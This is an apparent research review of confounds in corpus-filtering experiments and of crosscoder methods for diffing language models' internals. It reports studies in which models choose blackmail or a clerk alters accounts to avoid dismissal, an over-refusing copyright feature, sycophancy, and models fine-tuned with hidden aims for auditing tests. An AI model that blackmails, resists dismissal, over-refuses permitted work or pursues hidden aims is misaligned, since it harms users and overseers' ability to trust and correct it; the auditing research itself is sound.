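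A change in the order of the training data could also mislead a researcher who compares activations. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a model's activations encode how recently it trained on a piece of text. Two models trained on the same corpus in different orders might therefore differ internally from order alone.

Researchers can keep the order fixed by leaving each remaining document in its original position and putting replacements only in the gaps. Rathi and Radford's first method is simpler because it leaves all the text in place and ignores the model's predictions of marked tokens during training, so it needs no replacements. The random-removal control for this method ignores predictions of the same number of randomly chosen tokens, in stretches of similar length.

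### Lower ability and unfamiliar wording

Poor scans, for example, mainly affect a model's ability. Texts from 1930 were printed on paper, so software has to transcribe them. Levine and colleagues trained models on old texts that either people or conventional software had transcribed. With the same amount of computation, models learned only 30 percent as efficiently from the software's transcriptions as from the human ones, averaged over 63 tests. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Newer transcription software based on language models is more accurate, but it sometimes inserted modern facts into the old texts.

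Talkie's twin doesn't have this handicap. A weaker model might lose track of a long scenario and fail to carry out a deception, which would look like honesty. It might also give muddled answers that a judge marks as evasive. The transcription errors could also change whose writing influences the model most, because text-recognition software handles complicated layouts poorly and probably garbles newspaper columns more often than novels.

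One way to match ability is to compare talkie with an earlier checkpoint of the twin that does equally well on questions without anachronisms. But that checkpoint would also have had less training, and two models with the same average score can have different skills. Adding artificial scanning errors to the web text and training the twin again would be better.

Lower ability is less likely to explain Tice and colleagues' filtering result, because their filtered and unfiltered assistants had almost the same average score on seven general tests. The largest drop, from 33 to 28 percent, was on a test about the letters within words, which has no obvious connection with harmful choices.

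The wording of a test can also make one model look less able than it is. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, studied this with HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation. They removed questions about modern topics and had Claude rewrite questions from the remaining set in old-fashioned prose. For instance, "baking cookies" might become baking biscuits at the hearth. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. TypewriterLM is their model, trained on text from 1700 to 1913.

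| Base model | Training text | Original questions | Modern topics removed | Rewritten in older prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | Old | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| Talkie | Old | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Modern | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | Modern | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |

Removing modern topics made little difference, but rewriting the questions lowered the scores of the two models trained on modern text by 12 and 7 points. Talkie and GPT-2 XL score almost the same on the original questions, while talkie scores 11 points higher on the rewritten ones. Rewriting may have changed the difficulty, but a general change in difficulty would not explain why the modern models' scores fell while TypewriterLM's rose. A researcher comparing the dispositions of talkie and its twin should therefore ask every question in both styles.

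### Ignorance that looks like good behaviour

A model that doesn't understand a temptation can't be tempted by it. Olmo, for example, seldom resorted to blackmail because it seldom noticed the opportunity. Ignorance can distort multiple-choice tests as well. Let *u* be the share of scenarios that a model understands, *m* the rate at which it picks the harmful action in those, and *g* the rate at which it picks the harmful action when it doesn't understand. Its score is

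*um* + (1 − *u*)*g*.

Suppose an unfiltered model understands 90 percent of the scenarios, a filtered one understands 50 percent, and both pick the harmful action in 45 percent of those they understand. In the rest, they lean towards the more respectable-sounding answer and pick the harmful one only 20 percent of the time. Overall, the unfiltered model picks the harmful action in 42.5 percent of scenarios and the filtered one in 32.5 percent, a 10-point gap between two models with the same disposition. Ignorance can also make a model look worse. If both models pick the harmful action in 10 percent of the scenarios they understand and choose at random in the rest, the unfiltered model scores 14 percent and the filtered one 30 percent.

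A model's unfamiliarity with a subject can also look like caution. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model pretrained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, and someone who saw only its refusals might have called it careful. The model pretrained with placeholders in place of medical tokens learned the distinction much better. It refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests.

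Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model learned to separate words it had trained on from words it hadn't. In support of this, the filtered models' activations distinguished medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered model's did, but were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A model could likewise refuse to discuss shutting down an AI because its training data contained little about the subject, even if it had learned no position on whether an AI should resist.

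Several simple checks can reveal such ignorance. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer would score 46 percent on the public version of their biology test, so they dropped questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. A researcher could test dilemmas in the same way by showing a model the two possible actions without the scenario. If its choices hardly change, it is probably reacting to the wording of the actions.

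A researcher can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about the target topic well when given a passage containing the answer. Before each dilemma, the researcher could give both models a short, neutral briefing on what the AI in the scenario can do and what each action would lead to. If the gap between the models then disappears, it was probably due to missing knowledge. The researcher could also ask each model which action would give the AI more control, and compare the two only on dilemmas where both answer correctly.

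A more thorough control would replace the removed documents with plain factual text about AI rather than random documents. This text could include manuals and explanations of how language models work, but nothing about how AIs treat people. If a model trained on this corpus still makes fewer harmful choices than the unfiltered model, ignorance about AI becomes a much weaker explanation for the difference.

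Baines and colleagues made a similar swap in their experiment with trading crews. They replaced documents that showed dispatchers following two of the charter's rules with the same amount of text that only described such dispatchers. The charter documents then had less effect on whether models followed those two rules. Because the subject and the amount of text stayed the same, the weaker effect can be attributed to the missing demonstrations.

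Without a control on the same topic, researchers can easily misread the effect of added documents. O'Brien and colleagues mixed deliberately false biology papers into midtraining, expecting them to suppress dangerous knowledge further, but the filtered models' scores on the target questions often rose. The team suspects that the papers made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the questions.

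### Leaks

Text meant to be excluded from a corpus often gets through the filters. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases from the training data of talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model. But when someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several of his New Deal laws, with some wrong dates. It can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

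Leaks can happen in many ways, such as when a library records the wrong date for a book or a later editor adds an introduction or footnotes. Luo and colleagues traced their model's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a series that began before 1913 and was catalogued under the date of its first volume. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, mentions another developer who trained on texts dated before 1424 and later found eighteenth-century editorial material in 19 percent of the documents.

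A leak makes the reference model more like the model under study, so it is more likely to hide a difference than to create one. If talkie and its twin showed the same distrust of machines, a critic could attribute this to post-war science fiction that had leaked into talkie's training data. Outsiders would find this hard to check without that data. In his blog post *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) noted at the launch that the weights were open and hoped the team would later release the data too.

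Luo and colleagues measured leaks by asking several models about historical events. By the more lenient of two criteria, talkie's chat version gave some correct information about 53.3 percent of the events before its cutoff and 0.9 percent of the later ones. Readers need the first figure to interpret the second, because a model that can't recall anything will pass any test for leaks. Talkie's base version, for example, recalled only 8.8 percent of the earlier events, so its 0.3 percent for later events is weaker evidence against leaks than it looks.

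Another method measures how surprising a text is to a model, in bits per byte:

surprise = −log₂ p(text) / (length of the text in bytes).

Modern terms should surprise a model trained only on old text, but some terms are hard for any model to predict. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a study of models trained on Polish text from before 1918, allows for this by comparing two gaps:

(modern − period) for the historical model − (modern − period) for an ordinary model.

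Modern terms were 3.13 bits per byte more surprising than period terms for the smaller of its two models, but 0.28 bits per byte less surprising for an ordinary Polish model of about the same size. This difference of 3.41 bits per byte can't be due to modern terms being harder for both models.

The same subtraction could help with dispositions. A researcher could measure how often each model picks the harmful action in dilemmas, subtract how often it picks the worse answer to harmless questions of similar length and style, and compare the models on the difference. This should cancel at least some of the effects of general ability and unfamiliar wording.

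None of these methods is good at finding leaked attitudes. Luo and colleagues point out that modern social values could have entered their corpus without showing up in a test about events. To find such values, researchers would have to draw particular answers from the model and judge whether people of the period would have given them.

### Post-training that brings the material back

Even if a subject is perfectly filtered out of the pretraining corpus, the model can still learn about it in post-training. Talkie's makers avoided ready-made chat data because it would have taught the model modern facts and modern ideas of how an assistant behaves. They began post-training with questions and answers made from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge in preference training, which raised talkie's average rating for following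 instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from a modern AI inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. After this kind of training, an earlier 7-billion-parameter version answered in the style of listicles. If the chat version of talkie turned out to be modest and eager to help, the reason could be Claude's feedback rather than the manners of 1930. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, found that talkie was only moderately good at writing in the style of a given decade and that no model fully escaped a style common to language models.

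Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing answers to contain only words from a source passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Claude still wrote the first thousand instructions, and language models helped select the examples, so modern preferences could have influenced the choice of old text.

A small amount of text may be enough to undo a filter. In *DETER* (2026), a model pretrained without medical documents needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues found filtering much harder to undo, with its effects lasting through 305 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology papers. Their models were trained on far more data, and they measured correct answers to questions rather than text prediction. A model can probably learn a field's vocabulary and style long before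 it learns the facts.

A model pretrained on data filtered to remove text about AI still gets plenty of material related to AI in ordinary post-training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 4 billion tokens, mostly conversations with an AI assistant. This may be one reason the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models narrowed. The same conversations could also widen a gap, because a model trained on little else about AI may learn what an assistant is entirely from them.

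To control for this, researchers can apply the pretraining filter to the post-training data as well, and test the base models before any post-training. Any judge model used for preference training should be the same for both models, and preferably one that wasn't trained on the missing subject. Levine and colleagues hope to use their own vintage base models as judges in future.

### What talkie and its twin could show

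Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the pair's dispositions. The published tests of talkie cover its abilities, style and knowledge of history. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) proposes using such models to study how people think today, rather than to compare the models' dispositions.

With so many confounds, a difference between talkie and its twin would be hard to interpret, but a similarity could be informative. If both base models praised weak poems, overstated their certainty, or changed their answer when a doctor described survival instead of death, web text would not be necessary for these tendencies, because talkie's corpus contains almost none. They might come from human writing in general or from next-token prediction itself. The same trait could still have different causes in the two models, but that becomes less plausible as they share more traits.

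The researcher should compare the base models, or give both models the same post-training. The published twin is a base model, so comparing it with talkie's chat version would mix the effects of the corpus with those of Claude's feedback. Since base models don't reliably answer questions, the researcher could begin each prompt with a few example exchanges, changing only the style of English between the two models.

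Questions about AI would need more adaptation, because talkie's corpus predates language models and servers. A researcher could replace the AI with a clerk who learns that his employer plans to dismiss him and who could alter the accounts to prevent it. This test would measure how each model predicts a subordinate will behave, which may matter for how the model behaves as an assistant. It would not isolate the effect of stories about artificial minds, and a corpus from before 1931 also contains such stories. *Frankenstein* was published in 1818, and robots wipe out humanity in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*

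### Controls for each confound

No single control arm covers all of these problems. Removing text at random, for example, tests the effect of repeated text but leaves the model's knowledge of AI almost intact, so it can't test the effect of ignorance about AI.

| Confound | Control | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The filter removes neighbouring topics | Remove only the neighbours and keep the target | Some text may affect the trait without mentioning the topic |
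| Repeated or new text fills the gap | Remove the same amount at random and fill the gap the same way | The missing topic may matter only because the model is now ignorant of it |
| The order of the data changes | Keep every remaining document in its original position | Runs can still diverge by chance |
| General ability falls | Compare models with equal scores, or degrade the other corpus in the same way | The models may differ in skills that the matching tests don't cover |
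| The wording favours one model | Ask every question in both styles | Rewriting may change the difficulty |
| The model doesn't understand the scenario | Add neutral text on the same topic, give a briefing, and ask about the consequences of each action | Neutral text may carry attitudes of its own |
| Removed material leaks in | Test recall and surprise against an ordinary model | Leaked values are harder to detect than leaked facts |
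| Post-training restores the material | Filter the post-training data too, use the same judge, and test the base models | The judge may give both models its own preferences |

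## Can the differences be found inside two separately trained models?

The comparisons between corpora described so far rely almost entirely on behaviour, so they can miss a trait that nobody thought to test for. Comparing the models' activations might reveal such a trait, because a model computes activations on any text, not just text written as a test.

### Why the activations can't be subtracted

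At each token, a layer of a model produces a vector of activations, often several thousand numbers long. A concept such as "this text is in French" often corresponds to a direction in that vector space. Minder and colleagues could subtract a base model's activations from those of its fine-tuned version because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and changes most of these directions only slightly.

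Two models that started from different random weights have no such common layout. Suppose that, in a toy model with only two numbers per token, one model represents French as (1, 0) and the other as (0, 1). Both represent the same thing, but subtracting the second from the first gives (1, −1), which looks like a large difference. Training doesn't favour either layout, because you could renumber the components of a network's activations, rearrange the weights to match, and get exactly the same output.

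Models from different developers may also produce lists of different lengths and split text into different tokens. Jiralerspong and Bricken handled the difference in tokens by matching the text. If one model treats "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", their procedure extends the shorter piece until both pieces cover the same text, then takes each model's activations at the last token. The procedure aligned more than 99 percent of 1,000 sample texts.

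### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024. It extends the sparse autoencoder to several sets of activations at once, such as those from two models.

1. Both models process the same text, and the researcher records their activations xᴬ and xᴮ at matching positions.
2. An encoder turns each pair into a single list of feature activations f₁, f₂, and so on, nearly all of them zero.
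3. Each feature i has two decoder vectors, dᵢᴬ for the first model and dᵢᴮ for the second. The sum of all fᵢdᵢᴬ is an estimate of xᴬ, and the sum of all fᵢdᵢᴮ is an estimate of xᴮ.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the vectors to make the estimates accurate while using few features.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write the quantity to minimise as

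‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖),

averaged over the text. Here x̂ is an estimate, ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, and λ sets the penalty for using features. In the French example, one feature could have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the apparent difference would vanish.

To find features that belong to one model, researchers compare the lengths of the two vectors. The relative decoder norm is

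Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖).

It is about 0.5 for a feature that contributes equally to both models, close to 1 for one that contributes only to model A, and close to 0 for one that contributes only to model B.

Standard crosscoders are biased towards shared features. If a feature improves the estimate for one model by b and adds a penalty of c, an exclusive feature lowers the loss by b − c and a shared one by 2(b − c). The dictionary has limited room, so most of the features it learns are shared. An exclusive feature tends to be learned only if it is active on many unrelated texts, which makes it hard to interpret. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with its fine-tuned version, the exclusive features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones. They reproduced this pattern with artificial data, but only when the dictionary wasn't much larger than the number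 of true features. For real models, even their largest dictionaries are far too small to avoid the pattern.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* found the opposite error: standard crosscoders often mislabel features as specific to a chat model. Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch, substantially reduced the problem. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) also calls the relative decoder norm noisy, because many of the features it picks out correspond to concepts both models have.

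### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken changed the crosscoder design to make features exclusive to one model easier to find. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary before training. In the main version, 5 percent of the 131,072 features are reserved for model A, 5 percent are reserved for model B, and the rest are shared. A reserved feature's vector for the other model is fixed at zero, so training cannot turn it into a shared feature.

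Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the new design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which were present in only one of two simulated models. It recovered more of the 102 than a standard crosscoder did, but usually also produced more false positives. They accept the extra false positives because an auditor can check and discard them, but won't see a feature the method missed.

A drawback is that training tends to fill the reserved places regardless of how much the models differ. In a comparison of Llama and Qwen, 79 percent of Llama's reserved places and 90 percent of Qwen's were filled. Those percentages depend on how many places the researchers reserved, so they can't measure how different the models are.

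Even a lopsided result is hard to interpret. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) used the same idea, with equal reserved parts, on two image models, DINO and CLIP. Most of the feature groups it recovered from DINO were in DINO's reserved part, but most of those from CLIP were in the shared part. The paper leaves open whether CLIP's features are largely a subset of DINO's or are harder to recover.

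Training can also favor shared features. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary on four base models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters, and rewarded features that helped to reconstruct all four models' activations. Most of the resulting features were about equally useful for all four models, and the dictionary still explained 96.6 percent as much of the variation in their activations as four separate dictionaries did. A researcher can therefore get thousands of exclusive features or very few, depending on what the training rewards.

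### What the comparisons found

Jiralerspong and Bricken first compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers. Half of the text came from the web and half from chatbot conversations. Claude described each feature based on the texts that activated it most, then flagged descriptions that seemed relevant to safety. The table shows how many features remained at each step.

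| Step | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved features | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| In use | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| In use and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged as potentially important | 251 | 351 |
| Presented as main findings | 4 | 1 |

Qwen's main feature concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Three narrower features concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to developing countries. Llama's feature concerned American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great.

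To test what a feature does, the researchers steered each model by adding a multiple of the feature's decoder vector to its activations while it wrote. Qwen normally refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Adding the CCP feature made it produce propaganda, and subtracting the feature made its answer more truthful. Adding the American exceptionalism feature turned Llama's balanced answers into assertions of American superiority. Claude rated answers to 30 questions for each feature, and the ratings confirmed both effects. Steering on the same themes had almost no effect in the other model.

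The second comparison was between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had trained on the output of its own larger model. The DeepSeek version also had a CCP feature. GPT-OSS had one feature that made it identify itself as ChatGPT and another that controlled whether it refused requests on copyright grounds. Strengthening the copyright feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly made up the requested text instead of reciting it.

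Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find political features because of earlier research, but they didn't know about the copyright difference beforehand. Finding it is therefore their best evidence that the method can discover something new, rather than only confirm a suspicion.

They also wanted a check that didn't depend on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a feature's vector. They then steered the first model with the original vector and the second with the translation, and Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is

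6 − similarity,

so 5 means that the effect did not transfer at all. All the political, identity and copyright features above scored 5. In a wider sample, the reserved features scored 5 more often than the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder.

A high score can also mean that the translation failed. One Llama feature made Llama talk about floating islands, but its translation made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". The feature scored 5, although Qwen presumably also has a concept of floating islands.

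### Exclusive features without exclusive behaviour

Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that most of the exclusive features don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. A random sample of those with perfect scores included hiking trails and severe winter weather for Llama, and leap years and traditional marriage customs for Qwen. Both models' reserved parts also contained features for hacking, sexual content, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules, but the models refused such requests in similar ways. The researchers suspect the models produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms.

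An exclusive feature is a direction in one model with no simple counterpart in the other. The other model may still have the concept. For example, Llama can explain the CCP's position on Taiwan even if no single direction makes it argue for that position.

The method can also miss a difference in disposition when both models have the relevant feature. In one test, the researchers took a direction that made Llama sycophantic, translated it through the shared features, and used it to make Qwen sycophantic. Two models could share such a direction and still flatter users at very different rates. The crosscoder is also trained on text fed to both models, so it captures how they represent a conversation but not necessarily what they would write next.

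Some findings depended on the particular crosscoder. The researchers repeated the Llama–Qwen comparison with different reserved shares and used three seeds for the 5 percent version.

| Feature | Standard crosscoder | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Found | Found | Found | 3 of 3 runs |
| American exceptionalism | Not found | Found | Found | 2 of 3 |
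| Chinese lending | Not found | Not found | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 |
| Falun Gong | Not found | Not found | Not found | 1 of 3 |

Llama and Qwen were the same in every run, so all the variation comes from the tool. Ordinary sparse autoencoders also vary between runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B using different seeds, and only 30 percent of the features were shared. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) used other models and a stricter matching rule, and matched fewer than 4 percent of features between seeds.

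This instability may matter less than it appears to from the figures. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that recurring features carry most of the useful signal. The others have little effect individually, but they tend to lie in the same regions of activation space across runs, as if each dictionary divided the same space differently. Comparing groups of related features might therefore be more reliable than comparing single features.

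### Why the origin remains unknown

Comparing Llama with Qwen can't establish that a feature came from pretraining, even a robust one such as CCP alignment, because the models also differ in architecture and post-training. Qwen may have learned official positions from Chinese news sites in pretraining, or from post-training examples of how to answer political questions. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features they found came from.

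A CCP feature in DeepSeek's version of Qwen could have come from Qwen's pretraining data or from the answers of another Chinese model that it was also trained on. Comparing Qwen's base model with Llama's would remove the effect of assistant training. If Qwen's base model already had the feature, the remaining possible causes would be the pretraining text and the architecture.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2026) avoids most of these confounds by comparing checkpoints from a single training run. The tokenizer, data mixture and training objective stay the same, so any change comes from further training. The paper covers Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each, usually comparing three checkpoints at a time. One Pythia set had checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

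Instead of relying on decoder norms, they measured what each feature contributes to choosing the right verb form, as in "the keys are" rather than "the keys is". The indirect effect, IE, is the change in the model's preference for the right form when a feature is set to zero. For checkpoints 1 and 2, the relative indirect effect is

|IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|).

A value near 1 means the feature matters mainly at the later checkpoint. Early features often responded to word fragments, such as the ending "-ists", while later ones represented more general grammatical ideas.

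The study is about grammar, but researchers could use the same method to see when a feature for flattery begins to influence a model's answers. With an open suite, they could then look up the text the model trained on around that time. They would still need a second model trained on different text to confirm the cause.

### Two seeds of one recipe

A crosscoder comparison would work much better with a corpus variant that has the same architecture and tokenizer than with another developer's model. Tice and colleagues released their 6.9-billion-parameter models partly for this purpose and suggest model diffing as one use. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison yet.

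Anyone who uses a crosscoder to compare models trained on different corpora will need to know how many exclusive features to expect when the corpora are the same. Running the crosscoder on two models trained with the same data and recipe but different seeds provides this baseline, because any exclusive features it reports can't be due to a difference in the text. If two seeds give 300 exclusive features and two corpora give 400, about three quarters of the 400 could be false alarms for an auditor interested in the corpus.

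There seems to be no published test of this kind. The closest is *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, in which Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small models from scratch on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. One was a dense model and the other a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. Their crosscoder found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts. About 18 percent of the features were therefore exclusive to one model, even though both were trained on the same data. However, the architectures differed, so this figure does not measure seed variance.

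Chaudhari and colleagues also noticed that the two decoder vectors of many supposedly shared features pointed in unrelated directions. They took this as a sign that the crosscoder overstates how much models share, but separately trained models have no common set of directions, so even a truly shared feature could have unrelated vectors.

The calibration wouldn't need new pretraining, because DataDecide includes three complete runs per corpus at 1 billion parameters. Two corpora give six models, which form six pairs with the same corpus and nine with different corpora. The researcher would train a crosscoder on each pair with identical settings and count the features exclusive to one model. An effect of the corpus should appear in most of the nine mixed pairs and rarely in the other six.

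Jiralerspong and Bricken used about 96 H100-hours to compare two much larger models, including collecting activations. At that rate, comparing all 15 pairs would take 1,440 H100-hours, about 7 percent of the compute needed to pretrain one of Tice and colleagues' models. Repeating some comparisons with a different crosscoder seed would separate variation caused by the crosscoder from variation between the models.

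A Dedicated Feature Crosscoder would use thousands of its reserved features for every pair of models, so counting them would be pointless. The researcher should count only those that pass a further test, such as producing, when steered, a behaviour that the other model doesn't show. A simple preliminary check is to compare a model with a copy whose activations have been randomly rotated. Because the two are the same model, any reserved feature that passes the test is a false positive.

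Researchers already calibrate measures of how similar two models' representations are. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recomputes the similarity many times after shuffling which activations belong to the same text, and gives a score above zero only if the real value is clearly higher than the shuffled ones. This shows how much similarity could arise by chance, but researchers need the second seed to learn how much difference could.

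A crosscoder may be unnecessary for models that are trained on different versions of the corpus but branch from a late checkpoint, such as Tice and colleagues' models with synthetic documents only in midtraining. These models' directions should still roughly line up with the unfiltered model's, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's might work as it does for fine-tuned models.

### A panel of reference models

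One reference model may be unusual by chance, but several are less likely to be unusual in the same way. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) train a dictionary on a panel of four models. They then use its features to reconstruct the activations of a fifth model as well as possible, and train a second dictionary on the part that the reconstruction misses.

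To test the method, they trained hidden aims into a Mistral model, such as promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The feature for the hidden aim ranked first among the leftover features. With an ordinary crosscoder on a pair of models, the highest-ranked related feature was ninth. The result is encouraging, although narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces in a model's activations.

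They also compared Qwen2.5 with Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo. The leftover features included a group about emergency powers, media restrictions and public order. On a set of prompts where Qwen always framed social issues in terms of law and order, suppressing these features reduced that framing to 42 percent of answers. Answers on unrelated subjects such as cooking and mathematics hardly changed. This result and the CCP feature in Qwen3 make a real political difference between Qwen and Western models more plausible, but they don't show which stage of training produced it.

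The finding also depends on which models are in the panel. Wu and Che point out that another Chinese model in the panel might have accounted for the political features, and that anything all the panel models share will look normal. Some variation will also inevitably go unexplained. The share that the panel's features couldn't explain rose from 53 to 73 percent for Qwen when it was left out of the panel, but it also rose from 35 to 59 percent for Mistral.

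For a corpus variant, the panel could consist of several models trained with the unfiltered recipe from different seeds. The researcher would first attach another unfiltered model, trained from a new seed, to see how much is normally left over, and would then attach the filtered model.

### Do crosscoders find more than reading the answers does?

These methods are worth using only if they find differences that simpler methods miss. Kempf and colleagues compared a sparse-autoencoder method with their baseline, in which a language model lists and groups the differences between two models' answers. The sparse-autoencoder method runs both sets of answers through a separate "reader" model and looks for features that are more active on one set.

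The two methods were about equally accurate on new prompts, but the baseline's descriptions were more abstract, naming behaviours rather than particular words or symbols. In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the baseline reported that the newer one used more tables, while the feature-based method reported more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table. Each method also found differences that the other missed or described only indirectly. The feature-based method explicitly reported that the newer Gemini used more mathematical notation, and only the baseline reported that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

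The feature-based method in this study used only the answers of the models under comparison, not their activations, so the result doesn't show that crosscoders are unnecessary. Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user was female, because the assumption was never explicit in the answers they examined. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it.

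Reading the models' answers might well have uncovered some of the crosscoder's best findings. A few questions about Tiananmen Square would expose Qwen's refusals, and a few requests for song lyrics would expose GPT-OSS's. But it is hard to know in advance which topics to ask about. An auditor could use the crosscoder to find candidate topics, then read both models' answers to check whether they differ.
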